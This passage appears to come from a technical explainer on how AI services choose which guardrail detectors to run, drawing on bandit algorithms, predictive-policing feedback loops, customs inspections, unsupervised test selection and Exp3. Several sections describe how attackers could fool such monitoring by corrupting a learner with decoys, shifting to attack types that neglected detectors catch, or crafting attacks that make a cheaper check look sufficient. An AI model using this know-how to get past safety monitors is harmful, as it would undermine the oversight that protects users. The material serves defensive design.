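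A few false results leave most majorities unchanged. However, the proof treats a block's majority as reliable whenever more than half of its results are genuine, and that condition is too weak. If a block has two detections and one miss, falsifying one detection reverses the majority even though two of the three results are still genuine. The proof also assumes an oblivious attacker.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested M²UCB-V on simulated clicks based on ratings of restaurants, films and musicians. They reversed all the observed clicks in up to 25% of 40,000 rounds. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on the restaurant and film data at corruption rates from 5% to 25%. On the music data it did best up to 15%, but the algorithm by Xie and colleagues was slightly better at 20% and above. FTRL, a randomised method meant to handle both random and hostile conditions, did well without corruption but was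 the worst of the five algorithms at rates above 5%.

All the false clicks came at the start, so even at the highest corruption rate the algorithms had 30,000 clean rounds to recover. Real attackers could send decoys for as long as the service runs. The corruption term in the regret bound for M²UCB-V is proportional to the number of options times C. If attackers falsify 1% of rounds and there are ten checks, this product equals 10% of the number of rounds and keeps growing while the attack continues.

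Protecting against decoys also conflicts with adapting to new attacks. M²UCB-V assumes that the true rates never change, so it keeps using old results after attackers have switched methods. A learner that used only the last 235 rounds would respond to the switch much sooner, but 235 rounds of decoys would replace all of that data.

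## How a learner starves the detectors it rarely runs: the policing model

A learner that runs a check less often collects less evidence about it, so an early mistake can last a long time. Police departments that let software choose their patrol areas have the same problem, because officers mostly record crime where the software sends them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse this loop with a simple model that also fits guardrails.

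### The urn model

A police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back, so each area gets patrols in proportion to its recorded crimes. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The model favours the police by assuming that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate.

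Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with n_A red balls and n_B black ones, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from the Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. This distribution doesn't depend on the crime rate, and more patrolling never reveals that the two areas have the same rate.

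If the rates differ, the probability that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B and equal numbers of balls, B gets 52.4% of the new balls. That gives it more patrols, which give it an even larger share of the next balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Ignoring chance variation, each colour grows according to

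n_A / (starting n_A) = (n_B / starting n_B)^(λ_A/λ_B)

If each area starts with 100 balls, B needs about 3 trillion discoveries to reach 90% of the patrols. With rates of 10% and 20%, it needs about 8,000 discoveries, which take roughly 48,000 days. When the rates are close, the starting counts matter far more in practice than the difference in crime rates.

The model also applies to a service that has time to run only one detector per request and chooses each detector in proportion to its past detections. In the earlier two-check example, check A catches 72% of today's attacks and check B catches 12%. If both start with ten detections, B's share of the runs falls to 1% after about 3,600 attacks.

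Whether that is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. If detection rates never change, a service whose only goal is to catch as many attacks as possible should always run the better detector. The loop makes that service catch fewer attacks if the better detector starts with a short record or if the rates change later.

### The Oakland simulations

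Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to drug crime in Oakland, California. They used data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a study of PredPol, a patrol-planning program then used in Los Angeles and other US cities. The starting counts came from police records, and the estimate of actual drug use came from health surveys.

| Area | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated incidents per day |
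|---|---|---|
| Most recorded crime | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If patrols were proportional to drug use, the top area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the second area and 61.0% when paired with the random one. The researchers simulated each pair 1,000 times over 1,000 days. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In both pairs, the top area's share converged to 100%. The results were similar without the disappearing balls.

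Crimes that residents report partly fix this problem, because the reports arrive no matter where the officer is. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, the top area's share no longer rose to 100%, but it still settled too high. The paper's formula puts it at about 60% where the correct share is 56.7%, and at 66% where the correct share is 61.0%.

This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. For an AI service, the equivalent of these reports would be user complaints and warnings from outside researchers. They could reveal some attacks that the chosen detector missed, but people who succeed with a jailbreak have little reason to report it.

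Simpler methods than PredPol can also create such a loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore under PredPol and two simpler methods that map where past crimes were densest. Patrols became more concentrated under all three. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of eight settings, but by the last day the density map that used the longer crime history did best in six.

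### Correcting for how often a detector runs

In the urn model, many discoveries count as a sign of high crime, even if they only reflect many visits. Ensign and colleagues fix this by discarding some discoveries. After the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department ignores 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

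To see why this works, let *x* be A's share of the patrols. On a given day, the urn gains a red ball with probability *x*·λ_A·(1 − *x*) and a black one with probability (1 − *x*)·λ_B·*x*. Both probabilities contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in proportion to the true rates, and the urn converges to the correct split.

Another way to make the same correction is to keep every discovery and divide it by the probability of the visit that produced it. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and use it for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

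Suppose a service runs detector A on 99% of a million requests and detector B on the other 1%, and each flags one in every 1,000 requests it checks. A flags about 990 requests and B flags about 10. Dividing each count by the detector's share of runs gives 990/0.99 = 1,000 for A and 10/0.01 = 1,000 for B, so the detectors are equally good.

The correction removes the bias but can't make up for missing data. B's count could easily have been 5 or 15 by chance, which would have made its corrected total 500 or 1,500. If B had never run, it would have no count to correct.

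The researchers also applied the repair to PredPol by filtering the crime records it learned from, without changing the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unfiltered version's patrol shares fluctuated wildly and didn't converge to the correct ones. With the filter, they still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. The repair applies only to crimes that officers discover, because residents' reports don't depend on where the patrols go.

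### How long a rare detector needs

Some useful detectors hardly ever fire. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, a detector that fires on one request in 10,000 could be catching a tenth of them. The probability that it fires at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The chance of at least one detection reaches 95% at about 30,000 runs. A service that tries the detector on 100 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no detections, and might conclude that the detector is useless. Under the urn rule, a detector that starts with no detections never runs.

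An exploration floor prevents this starvation by running every detector on at least a fixed share of requests. With a floor of 1%, a detector that runs only at that rate needs 3 million requests to reach 30,000 runs. A floor of 10% cuts this to 300,000 requests and a floor of 0.1% raises it to 30 million, but the number of extra runs is the same in each case. If the detector is an LLM judge that takes 1.5 seconds per run, 30,000 runs take 12.5 hours in total.

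One detection shows only that the detector can fire. To distinguish it reliably from a detector that fires twice as often, the service needs about 235,000 runs of each, which takes 23.5 million requests with a 1% floor.

Running all the checks on the same sample is most efficient, because each sampled request then provides evidence about every detector. The preferred check still runs, so no detections are lost. If the service has time for only one check per request, exploring means skipping the preferred check on those requests. In the two-check example, giving B 1% of the requests lowers the detection rate from 72% to 71.4%.

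A floor also limits the noise in the weighted counts. If every check runs on at least 1% of requests, no detection has a weight above 100.

### Which bandit algorithms escape the loop

Most bandit algorithms divide a detector's detections by its number of runs, so a detector doesn't score higher just because it runs more often. They can still collect too little evidence about some detectors. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best record so far, may never return to a detector that did badly in its first few runs.

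*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claim most likely to be fraudulent. Two characteristics of a claim affect the probability of fraud, and the insurer has to learn how much each matters. It keeps choosing claims with the maximum value of both, so it can learn only their combined effect. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates have settled on the wrong values.

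The insurer learned the right values when it chose claims at random, with odds proportional to each claim's predicted probability of fraud. This resembles the urn rule, but the odds depend on the estimated fraud rate rather than on the number of frauds already found.

Algorithms that use an upper confidence bound, such as CascadeUCB1, still run a detector with a poor record, but very rarely. In the two-check example, such an algorithm would run check B fewer than 60 times in the first million attacks.

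Thompson sampling has a similar weakness. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's possible success rates, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. When Revelas and colleagues divided claims into 50 groups, Thompson sampling soon learned the high fraud rates but still had poor estimates of the low ones after 1,000 investigations.

| Rule | How often it runs a detector with a poor record |
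|---|---|
| Greedy | Only if the leader's record becomes worse |
| In proportion to past detections (the urn) | A shrinking share of the time |
| Upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling | Less and less often, but never zero |
| Exploration floor, including Exp3's built-in exploration | At least a fixed share of the time |

If detection rates never change, the approach in the third row is usually good enough, because a clearly worse detector needs little retesting. If attackers can change the rates, only the approach in the last row is guaranteed to keep collecting new evidence.

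### Evidence from customs and tax inspections

Customs offices can inspect only some of the goods that enter a country, and they learn whether a shipment was fraudulent only if they inspect it. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested whether customs offices should reserve some inspections for exploration. They used data from three African countries, which the paper calls M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew which shipments were fraudulent and could simulate the results of fewer inspections.

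Each simulation began with a month of data. The inspection rate then fell from 100% to 10% in weekly steps and stayed there for the remaining years. Every week, a model called DATE ranked the new shipments by suspicion and then retrained on the inspection results. In one version, DATE chose all the shipments to inspect. In another, it chose 90% of them and the rest were picked at random. The scores below show the extra tax collected as a share of the most that inspecting 10% of shipments could have raised.

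| Who chose the shipments | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATE alone | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| DATE 90%, random 10% | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| Random alone | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

In country T, DATE alone did little better than random inspection, although it retrained every week. Its inspections covered about 411,000 items but only 1,392 importers. The random 10% of inspections in the mixed version reached 8,744 importers, and what DATE learned from them improved its own choices. Of the items that only the mixed version's DATE selected, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the unmixed version selected, which is below the country's overall fraud rate of 8.2%.

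One importer in country T made 59 shipments over two and a half years without being inspected, and eight of them were fraudulent. A random check then uncovered a fraud, and DATE caught several later ones. By Kim and colleagues' count, the mixed version inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern, while DATE alone inspected only 74 of them.

More sophisticated ways of choosing the exploratory inspections added little, raising the score in country T from 56.7% to at most 57.7%.

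The best amount of exploration varies by country. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the experiment with a different model and a fourth country, C. The best fixed share of random inspections was 10% in country T and 20% in country C, where exploration began to improve results only after about two years. In countries M and N, where trade patterns changed less, the model did best with no exploration.

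Mai and colleagues then let a variant of Exp3 choose the share, using each week's success rate as its reward. On its own, it did worse than no exploration in three of the four countries, but it did much better once they restricted it to shares close to a measure of how much incoming shipments had changed. In country T, the restricted version collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from new importers, compared with 1.1% without exploration. In country M, however, its success rate over the whole period was 59% of the maximum, compared with 65% without exploration.

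Greedy selection can work, and tax audits are an example. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated audit selection with US tax data from 2006 to 2014. After two years of random audits, each method chose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Variation between runs |
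|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random sampling weighted by predicted underpayment | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Greedy selection found the most unpaid tax, but its lead over the next two methods was within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that greedy selection explores by accident because tax returns vary so much and the model makes so many mistakes. The model also learns about many returns from each audit, whereas running one guardrail may reveal little about another.

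But greedy selection gave a poor estimate of how much tax people underpaid overall. The third method in the table used inverse-probability weighting and was almost exactly right on average, but its estimates varied so much between runs that a single one would often be further from the truth than the greedy estimate.

### Attackers who move

The urn model's largest omission is that offenders never react to the patrols. The crime rate in each area stays the same even if no officer goes there. An attacker who notices that a service rarely runs a certain detector can switch to attacks that only this detector catches. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls such changes "adversarial drift", as opposed to natural drift in honest users' behaviour.

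In the two-check example, the urn rule runs check B on 1% of requests after about 3,600 attacks. If all attackers then switch to type Y, which A never catches, B catches 60% of the attacks it examines but at first only 0.6% of the total. A adds no new detections but keeps its 2,500 old ones, so B's share grows slowly. B reaches half of requests only after about 23,000 more attacks, and more than 20,000 of them get through.

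The repaired urn would have run B on 14% of requests from early on. This lowers the detection rate before the switch from 72% to 63%, but B catches 8.6% of type Y attacks immediately after it. A 1% floor lowers the earlier detection rate much less but gives very little direct protection. It does provide an early warning, since B has a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 500 type Y attacks. The service must then react to a handful of detections, and an attacker who needs only a few dozen attempts may already have finished.

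The customs data can't show how well exploration works against offenders who react. Officers were inspecting nearly every shipment when the importers made their declarations, so the importers had no neglected category to exploit. Kim and colleagues consider importers who work out how the model selects shipments. One of their methods switches to random exploration when the model performs badly, but they tested it on the same historical records.

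A customs officer who opens a shipment generally finds out whether it is fraudulent, but an AI service usually can't tell which of the requests it allowed were attacks. An exploration floor shows how often each detector fires, but not how many attacks get past all of them.

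## Choosing tests when missed attacks stay hidden: unsupervised sensor selection

An AI service usually can't recognise the attacks it let through, so it can count its detections but can't calculate a detection rate. If its checks caught 600 attacks last month, the total number of attacks could have been 700 or 6,000.

Doctors and airport security staff sometimes never find out whether a test gave the right answer. In *Unsupervised Sequential Sensor Acquisition*, Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2017) asked when a learner in this position can still choose the best test, using only how often the tests disagree with each other.

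### What disagreement reveals

The tests run in a fixed order, and each gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "attack" or "harmless". For each case, the learner decides where to stop and accepts the answer of the last test it ran. As with early exit, it doesn't see what the later tests would have said. It also never learns the true answer. Its goal is to stop at the test *j* with the lowest value of

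C_j + γ_j

where C_j is the cost of running all the tests up to *j*, and γ_j is the share of cases that test *j* gets wrong. The unit of cost is one wrong answer, so a cost of 0.05 means that running the tests on 100 cases is as bad as five wrong answers.

The learner knows the costs but not the error rates. To decide whether to continue from test *i* to a later test *j*, it needs to know how many errors this would remove. When two yes-or-no tests disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the later test is always the right one, the disagreement rate equals the reduction in errors. Otherwise, some disagreements are new errors that look like corrections:

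γ_i − γ_j = P(*i* and *j* disagree) − 2 × P(*i* is right and *j* is wrong)

The factor of 2 arises because we subtract each new error twice, once to remove it from the count of corrections and once to count it as an error. The learner can measure the first term on the right but not the second.

### Strong and weak dominance

Strong dominance means that whenever one test is right, every later test is right too. If Y is the true answer and Y_i is the answer of test *i*, then

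Y_i = Y ⇒ Y_j = Y for every *j* > *i*

The unmeasurable term is then zero, and disagreement shows exactly how much each later test improves on an earlier one.

Weak dominance allows later tests to make some new errors. Verma, Hanawal and colleagues (2019), in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection*, define it as follows, where *b* is the best test to stop at:

C_j − C_b > P(Y_b ≠ Y_j) for every *j* > *b*

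The condition requires that continuing to any test past the best stopping point cost more than it would be worth, even if the later test were right whenever the two disagreed. A learner that assumes later tests are right in every disagreement will then still stop in the right place. If the best stopping point is the last test, the condition holds automatically.

Here is an example with three tests, with all figures per 100 cases:

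| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Cost of running the tests up to this one | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 19 |

Test 2 is the best place to stop. Suppose it is right whenever test 1 is, so the two disagree on 12 cases. Continuing from test 1 to test 2 costs 5 more, so the learner continues. Continuing to test 3 costs another 8, and the learner's decision depends on how the errors of tests 2 and 3 overlap:

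| Errors that test 3 corrects | New errors that test 3 makes | Disagreements | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Stop at test 2 (right) |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | Stop at test 2 (right) |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | Run test 3 (wrong) |

Test 3 removes three errors overall in every row. Strong dominance holds in the first row, only weak dominance in the second, and neither in the third. In the third row, the 13 disagreements exceed the cost of 8, so the learner continues, which raises the total from 14 to 19.

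### Why more data doesn't help

A cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid this mistake. Suppose the tests give the same answers as in the third row, but test 3 is right in all 13 disagreements. Test 2 then makes 13 errors and test 3 makes none, so stopping at test 2 totals 19 and running test 3 totals 14. Running test 3 is now the better decision, although the learner gets the same answers as before.

Stopping at test 2 adds a loss of 5 per 100 cases in this version, and running test 3 adds the same loss in the original version. If the learner sometimes stops at test 2 and sometimes runs test 3, its losses in the two versions still add up to 5 per 100 cases. It therefore loses at least 2.5 per 100 cases in one of the versions, however many cases it handles.

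Verma and colleagues build on proofs by Hanawal and colleagues to show that weak dominance can't be relaxed further. An algorithm can learn the best stopping point in every problem that meets the condition, but no algorithm can do so for a larger set that includes all of these problems. The 2017 definition also allowed the extra cost to equal the disagreement rate. The later paper excludes this case because no finite amount of data can distinguish exact equality from a very slightly higher disagreement rate.

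### Learning the stopping point

USS-UCB, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, runs every test on the first case. It then tracks how often each pair of tests disagrees and adds an uncertainty bonus to each rate, as CascadeUCB1 does for detection rates. It looks for a test that seems worth its cost compared with the earlier ones, while no later test seems worth its cost.

Here the bonus favours running more tests. Subtracting it instead could make the learner stop too early and get no new results from the later tests.

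For any single problem that satisfies weak dominance, regret grows in proportion to ln *T*, where *T* is the number of cases, but it grows quickly if the extra cost is only slightly above the disagreement rate. Across all problems, ignoring logarithmic factors, worst-case regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3) under weak dominance and √*T* under strong dominance. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in either case.

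These guarantees are weak when attacks are rare. With three tests and an exploration parameter of 1, the full bounds for a million requests are about 150,000 errors under weak dominance and 26,000 under strong dominance. If 1% of requests are attacks, a service with no checks would make only 10,000 errors. The bounds fall below that 1% error rate only after about 5.5 billion requests under weak dominance and 8 million under strong dominance.

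Actual performance can be much better than such bounds. *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra, 2020) presents a version based on Thompson sampling that also had better numerical results than the earlier algorithms, but it still needs weak dominance.

### Results on medical records

The 2019 experiments used a diabetes dataset of 768 people and a heart disease dataset of 297. Each "test" was a classifier that used the information from all earlier stages plus some new information. For diabetes, the stages were patient history, a glucose test and an insulin test. For heart disease, the total cost of the tests was $32 after the first stage, $397 after the second and $601 after the third.

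| Share of wrong answers | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 31.3% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Heart disease | 29.3% | 20.2% | 14.8% |

Verma and colleagues tried five ways of weighing money against errors for each dataset. Weak dominance held in four of them, and there the average regret per case fell over the course of 10,000 cases. A learner that saw the true answers had lower regret, but the learner that didn't see them also learned to choose well. On artificial data, the researchers gradually changed the costs and found that regret changed sharply where weak dominance stopped holding. They checked whether weak dominance held by using the true answers, which a real user of the method wouldn't have.

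Weak dominance is harder to meet if the best stopping point varies from patient to patient. Verma, Hanawal and colleagues studied a version that chooses a stopping point for each patient in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sequential Selection with Contextual Information* (2020). Under three sets of costs, weak dominance held for only 7% to 22% of cases in the diabetes data and 14% to 24% in the heart data.

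These figures are low partly because of how the researchers simulated the tests. Each classifier gave a random answer based on its estimated probability of disease, so two identical classifiers that both estimated 70% would disagree 42% of the time. The algorithm still had a lower total cost than always stopping at test 2, always stopping at test 3 or choosing at random. But the comparison left out always stopping at test 1, which cost only 0.01, compared with at least 0.25 for test 2.

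### A language model with several exits

A text classifier can also give answers partway through its computation. *Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits* (Narayan, Hanawal and Bhardwaj, 2022) used a 12-layer language model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. It can stop at any of several exits, each of which gives an answer. The model was trained on one set of film reviews, and the researchers tested it on film reviews from IMDb and business reviews from Yelp.

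With four exits, strong dominance failed on 14.4% of IMDb reviews and 19.1% of Yelp reviews. On IMDb, the learner was still right 80.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the last exit, and used a quarter of the computation.

With eight exits on Yelp, strong dominance failed on more than half of the reviews. The learner's accuracy was 50.0%, no better than chance, compared with 77.7% for the last exit and 69.8% for a random choice of exit. On average, it used about a sixth of the full computation, equivalent to stopping after two of the 12 layers. The algorithm rates each exit by how often it disagrees with the first one, so an exit gets credit for disagreeing even when the first exit was right.

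Errors that all the exits share are a separate problem, because the exits agree and comparing their answers cannot reveal the mistake. All four exits were wrong on the same 6.6% of the IMDb reviews, which make up about two-fifths of the last exit's errors.

### Attacks that create misleading disagreement

The errors in these experiments happened by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately, for example by writing attacks that trigger a low-compute check but get past a higher-compute one. The record of such an attack is identical to that of a false alarm that the higher-compute check correctly cleared.

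Suppose a cheap check flags 10,000 out of a million requests. The expensive check would clear 9,000 of them, all harmless, and agree with the cheap check on everything else. If running it on all the requests costs as much as 9,200 errors, more than the 9,000 it would correct, weak dominance holds and the learner correctly relies on the cheap check alone.

Attackers then replace 500 of the harmless, unflagged requests with attacks that the cheap check flags and the expensive one clears. Disagreements rise to 9,500, so the expensive check now looks worth its cost. But it corrects 9,000 errors and makes 500 new ones, a net gain of only 8,500. The learner starts using it, and all 500 attacks get through. The logs would look the same if the cheap check had raised 500 more false alarms.

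This calculation treats a missed attack and a wrongly blocked request as equally bad. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the 500 misses do more than five times as much harm as the 9,000 false alarms would have done.

Attackers can also look for attacks that get past both checks. These don't violate either form of dominance, because both checks are wrong, and they don't change which check makes fewer errors. But the checks agree on them, so the service can't tell them apart from harmless requests.

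Attacks that neither check catches can also make other attacks easier. Suppose attackers have been using attacks that only the expensive check catches. If they switch to ones that neither check catches, the two checks disagree less often, just as they would if the attackers had given up. The learner may then stop running the expensive check on most requests, which lets the attackers return to their original method.

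### Planting attacks with known labels

Labelled examples can reveal some of these errors. Narayan and colleagues warn that dominance may stop holding when the inputs change, and they recommend checking it on a labelled sample of the new data first. A service can create part of such a sample by planting attacks in its traffic and running every check on them. Because it knows each one is an attack, it can measure miss rates directly, without assuming dominance. If a check catches 90 of 100 planted attacks, its estimated detection rate on attacks of that kind is 90%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

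Airports already do this with baggage scanners. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners' everyday work reveals little about how many they would miss. Many airports add X-ray images of threats to the images of some passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Many countries require this practice, but the added images aren't always convincing. Screeners in a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, judged that 24% of them had visible flaws and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios.

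*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends planting threats from a large collection that is representative of the items screeners need to find. Such a collection is hard to build when attackers are inventing new methods, because nobody knows what it would contain.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also has people try to carry guns and fake bombs through airport checkpoints. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 review of these tests by the US Government Accountability Office, found that one of the two TSA offices running them chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment, which gave "limited assurance" that it was testing the most likely threats. The TSA later concluded that the results weren't reliable enough for national analysis and introduced a more standardised programme in 2020. It had also set up a process in 2015 for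 resolving the weaknesses that tests found. Officials had submitted nine by September 2018, but the TSA had formally resolved none.

A service that learns its order of checks from planted attacks can make the same mistake as one that learns from detections. In the earlier two-check example, check A looks far better than check B if the planted attacks match the original traffic. After real attackers switch to type Y, which A never catches, A will still look better until someone changes the mix of planted attacks.

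Reporting results separately for each type would at least reveal this blind spot. But if attackers invent a type Z that gets past both checks, the planted attacks won't expose it until someone at the service thinks of it too. Human reviewers could find such attacks by reading randomly chosen requests, but they would have to read many harmless requests for each attack they found.

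## Learning against an opponent: Exp3 and policy regret

The guarantees in the previous sections all hold only if something stays constant or rarely changes, such as the detection rates or how the checks' errors overlap. Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") has no such requirement. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for a gambler whose opponent controls what every slot machine pays out.

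For guardrails, each slot machine is a check, and each detection earns a reward of 1. A service can use this rule even though it can't recognise the attacks it misses, because a missed attack and a harmless request both earn 0.

### Why a predictable choice fails

In the earlier two-check example, A catches 90% of type X attacks and no others, and B catches 60% of type Y attacks and no others. If the service always runs the check with the better record, attackers who can work out which check comes next will send type Y when it is A and type X when it is B, and every attack will get through. CascadeUCB1 has the same weakness because it chooses checks from their scores with no randomness.

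Suppose the service runs A on 600 of these attacks and B on 400. Attackers have then sent 600 attacks of type Y and 400 of type X. Running A every time would have caught 90% of the 400, or 360, and running B every time would have caught 60% of the 600, also 360. With any other split, always running one of the two would have caught more than 360. A predictable learner therefore has a regret of at least 360 per 1,000 attacks, whatever learning rule it uses.

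If the service instead picks the check at random for each request, attackers may know how often each check runs but not which one will run next. The table shows what happens when they know these probabilities and send the type of attack that is more likely to get through.

| Share of requests on which A runs | Type X caught | Type Y caught | Caught when attackers choose the type |
|---|---|---|---|
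| 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 48% | 18% |
| 40% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 60% | 54% | 24% | 24% |
| 80% | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

If A runs with probability *p*, the service catches 0.9*p* of type X and 0.6(1 − *p*) of type Y. The lower of these is highest when they are equal:

0.9*p* = 0.6(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.4

Running A 40% of the time therefore catches 36% of attacks whatever their type. No other policy can guarantee more, because attackers can randomly send 40% type X and 60% type Y. A then catches 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of attacks and B catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the service catches 36% whichever check it runs. This figure is the game value, the highest detection rate a defender can guarantee against any attacker by randomising.

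A service that knows both detection rates can calculate the 40% directly, and some systems for investigating intrusion alerts compute random policies this way. But when 80% of attacks are type X, as they are today, the fixed mix catches only 36% of all attacks, while running A every time would catch 72%. Exp3 can do nearly as well as A in that case without giving up the protection of the game value, and it doesn't need the detection rates.

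### How Exp3 chooses a check

Exp3 gives each of K checks a weight *w*, which starts at 1. For each request, it runs check *i* with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K

The designer sets γ between 0 and 1. The term γ/K is an exploration floor, so no check can starve.

If the check catches an attack, Exp3 divides the reward of 1 by the probability that this check would run. This is the inverse-probability weighting that also repairs the policing model. A check's estimated reward is *x*/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages out to its true reward *x*. Exp3 then updates the weight:

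new wᵢ = old wᵢ × exp(γ × estimated reward / K)

The weights of the other checks stay the same, as does the weight of a check that ran and caught nothing.

Here are two rounds with two checks and γ = 0.2, so each check always has at least a 10% chance of running:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Start of round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of A and B | 1 and 1 | 1.221 and 1 | 1.221 and 1.243 |
| Probabilities of A and B | 50% and 50% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 49.7% and 50.3% |
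| Check drawn | A | B | |
| Result | Catches an attack | Catches an attack | |
| Estimated reward | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1/0.46 = 2.17 | |

In round 1, A's weight becomes exp(0.2 × 2/2) = 1.221. In round 2, B's becomes exp(0.2 × 2.17/2) = 1.243. Each check has caught one attack, but B is slightly ahead because it was less likely to run when it caught its attack. If B's probability had fallen to the 10% floor, a single detection would have counted as 10 and multiplied its weight by 2.72, the largest increase one detection can cause.

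### What low regret guarantees

Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most

(e − 1)γG + K ln K / γ

where *e* is about 2.718 and G is the number of attacks that the best single check would have caught. A high γ spends more requests on exploration, while a low γ makes the weights adjust slowly. If the designer knows a number *g* that G won't exceed, the best compromise is γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)g)), or 1 if that is lower. Expected regret is then at most

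2.63 √(gK ln K)

For two checks and 10,000 attacks, *g* can be 10,000, and the bound is about 310 detections, or 3.1% of attacks. For a million attacks, the bound rises to about 3,100 detections, but this is only 0.3% of attacks. Exp3 may do much better than its bound, but no algorithm can guarantee a regret below √(KT)/20 over T rounds, which is about 7 detections for 10,000 attacks.

The bound also holds against attackers who know the algorithm and every past draw. Whatever mix they send, and however often they change it, the better single check would have caught at least 36% of the attacks. If at least 40% of the attacks were type X, running A every time would have caught at least 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the total. Otherwise, more than 60% were type Y, and running B every time would have caught over 36%. Exp3 comes within about 310 detections of the better check, so it catches at least 3,290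 out of 10,000 attacks on average. If attackers keep sending today's mix, then by the same bound Exp3 catches at least 6,890 on average.

Auer and colleagues prove this for any game of this kind, with any number of attack types. But the game value can be low. If attackers find a type Z that neither check catches, the value and the guarantee are both zero. The service also has to choose *g* in advance. A version called Exp3.1 avoids this by starting with a low guess and quadrupling it when the estimated rewards get too high, but its regret bound is about four times as large.

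These figures are averages over the algorithm's random draws, and a single run can do much worse. Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates vary widely, and Auer and colleagues calculate that in an unlucky run regret could grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T. A variant called Exp3.P adds a bonus for uncertainty to make bad runs rarer. For two checks and a million attacks, its regret has a 95% chance of staying below about 30,000, or 3% of attacks.

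Regret also compares the learner only with a single check that runs throughout. Suppose attackers send today's mix for 3,600 attacks and then switch entirely to type Y. At the switch, A's estimated total is about 2,590 detections and B's is about 430. B then gains 0.6 per attack, so it needs about 3,600 more attacks to catch up. That is far fewer than the urn rule's 23,000, but most of those 3,600 attacks still get through.

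Exp3.S, another variant, reacts faster because it adds a small share of the total weight to every check after each round, so no check falls too far behind. Its guarantee is measured against a defender who changes checks at the right moments. If 5,000 type X attacks arrive and then 5,000 of type Y, running A every time would catch 4,500, and Exp3 guarantees about 4,190. Switching from A to B halfway would catch 7,500. Exp3.S guarantees about 5,740 if the designer allows for one switch, but each additional switch weakens the guarantee.

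### When attacks are rare

On a public service, the best check's total is far smaller than the number of requests. If a million requests include 100 attacks and the designer sets *g* to the number of requests, the bound for two checks is about 3,100 detections, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 attacks to detect.

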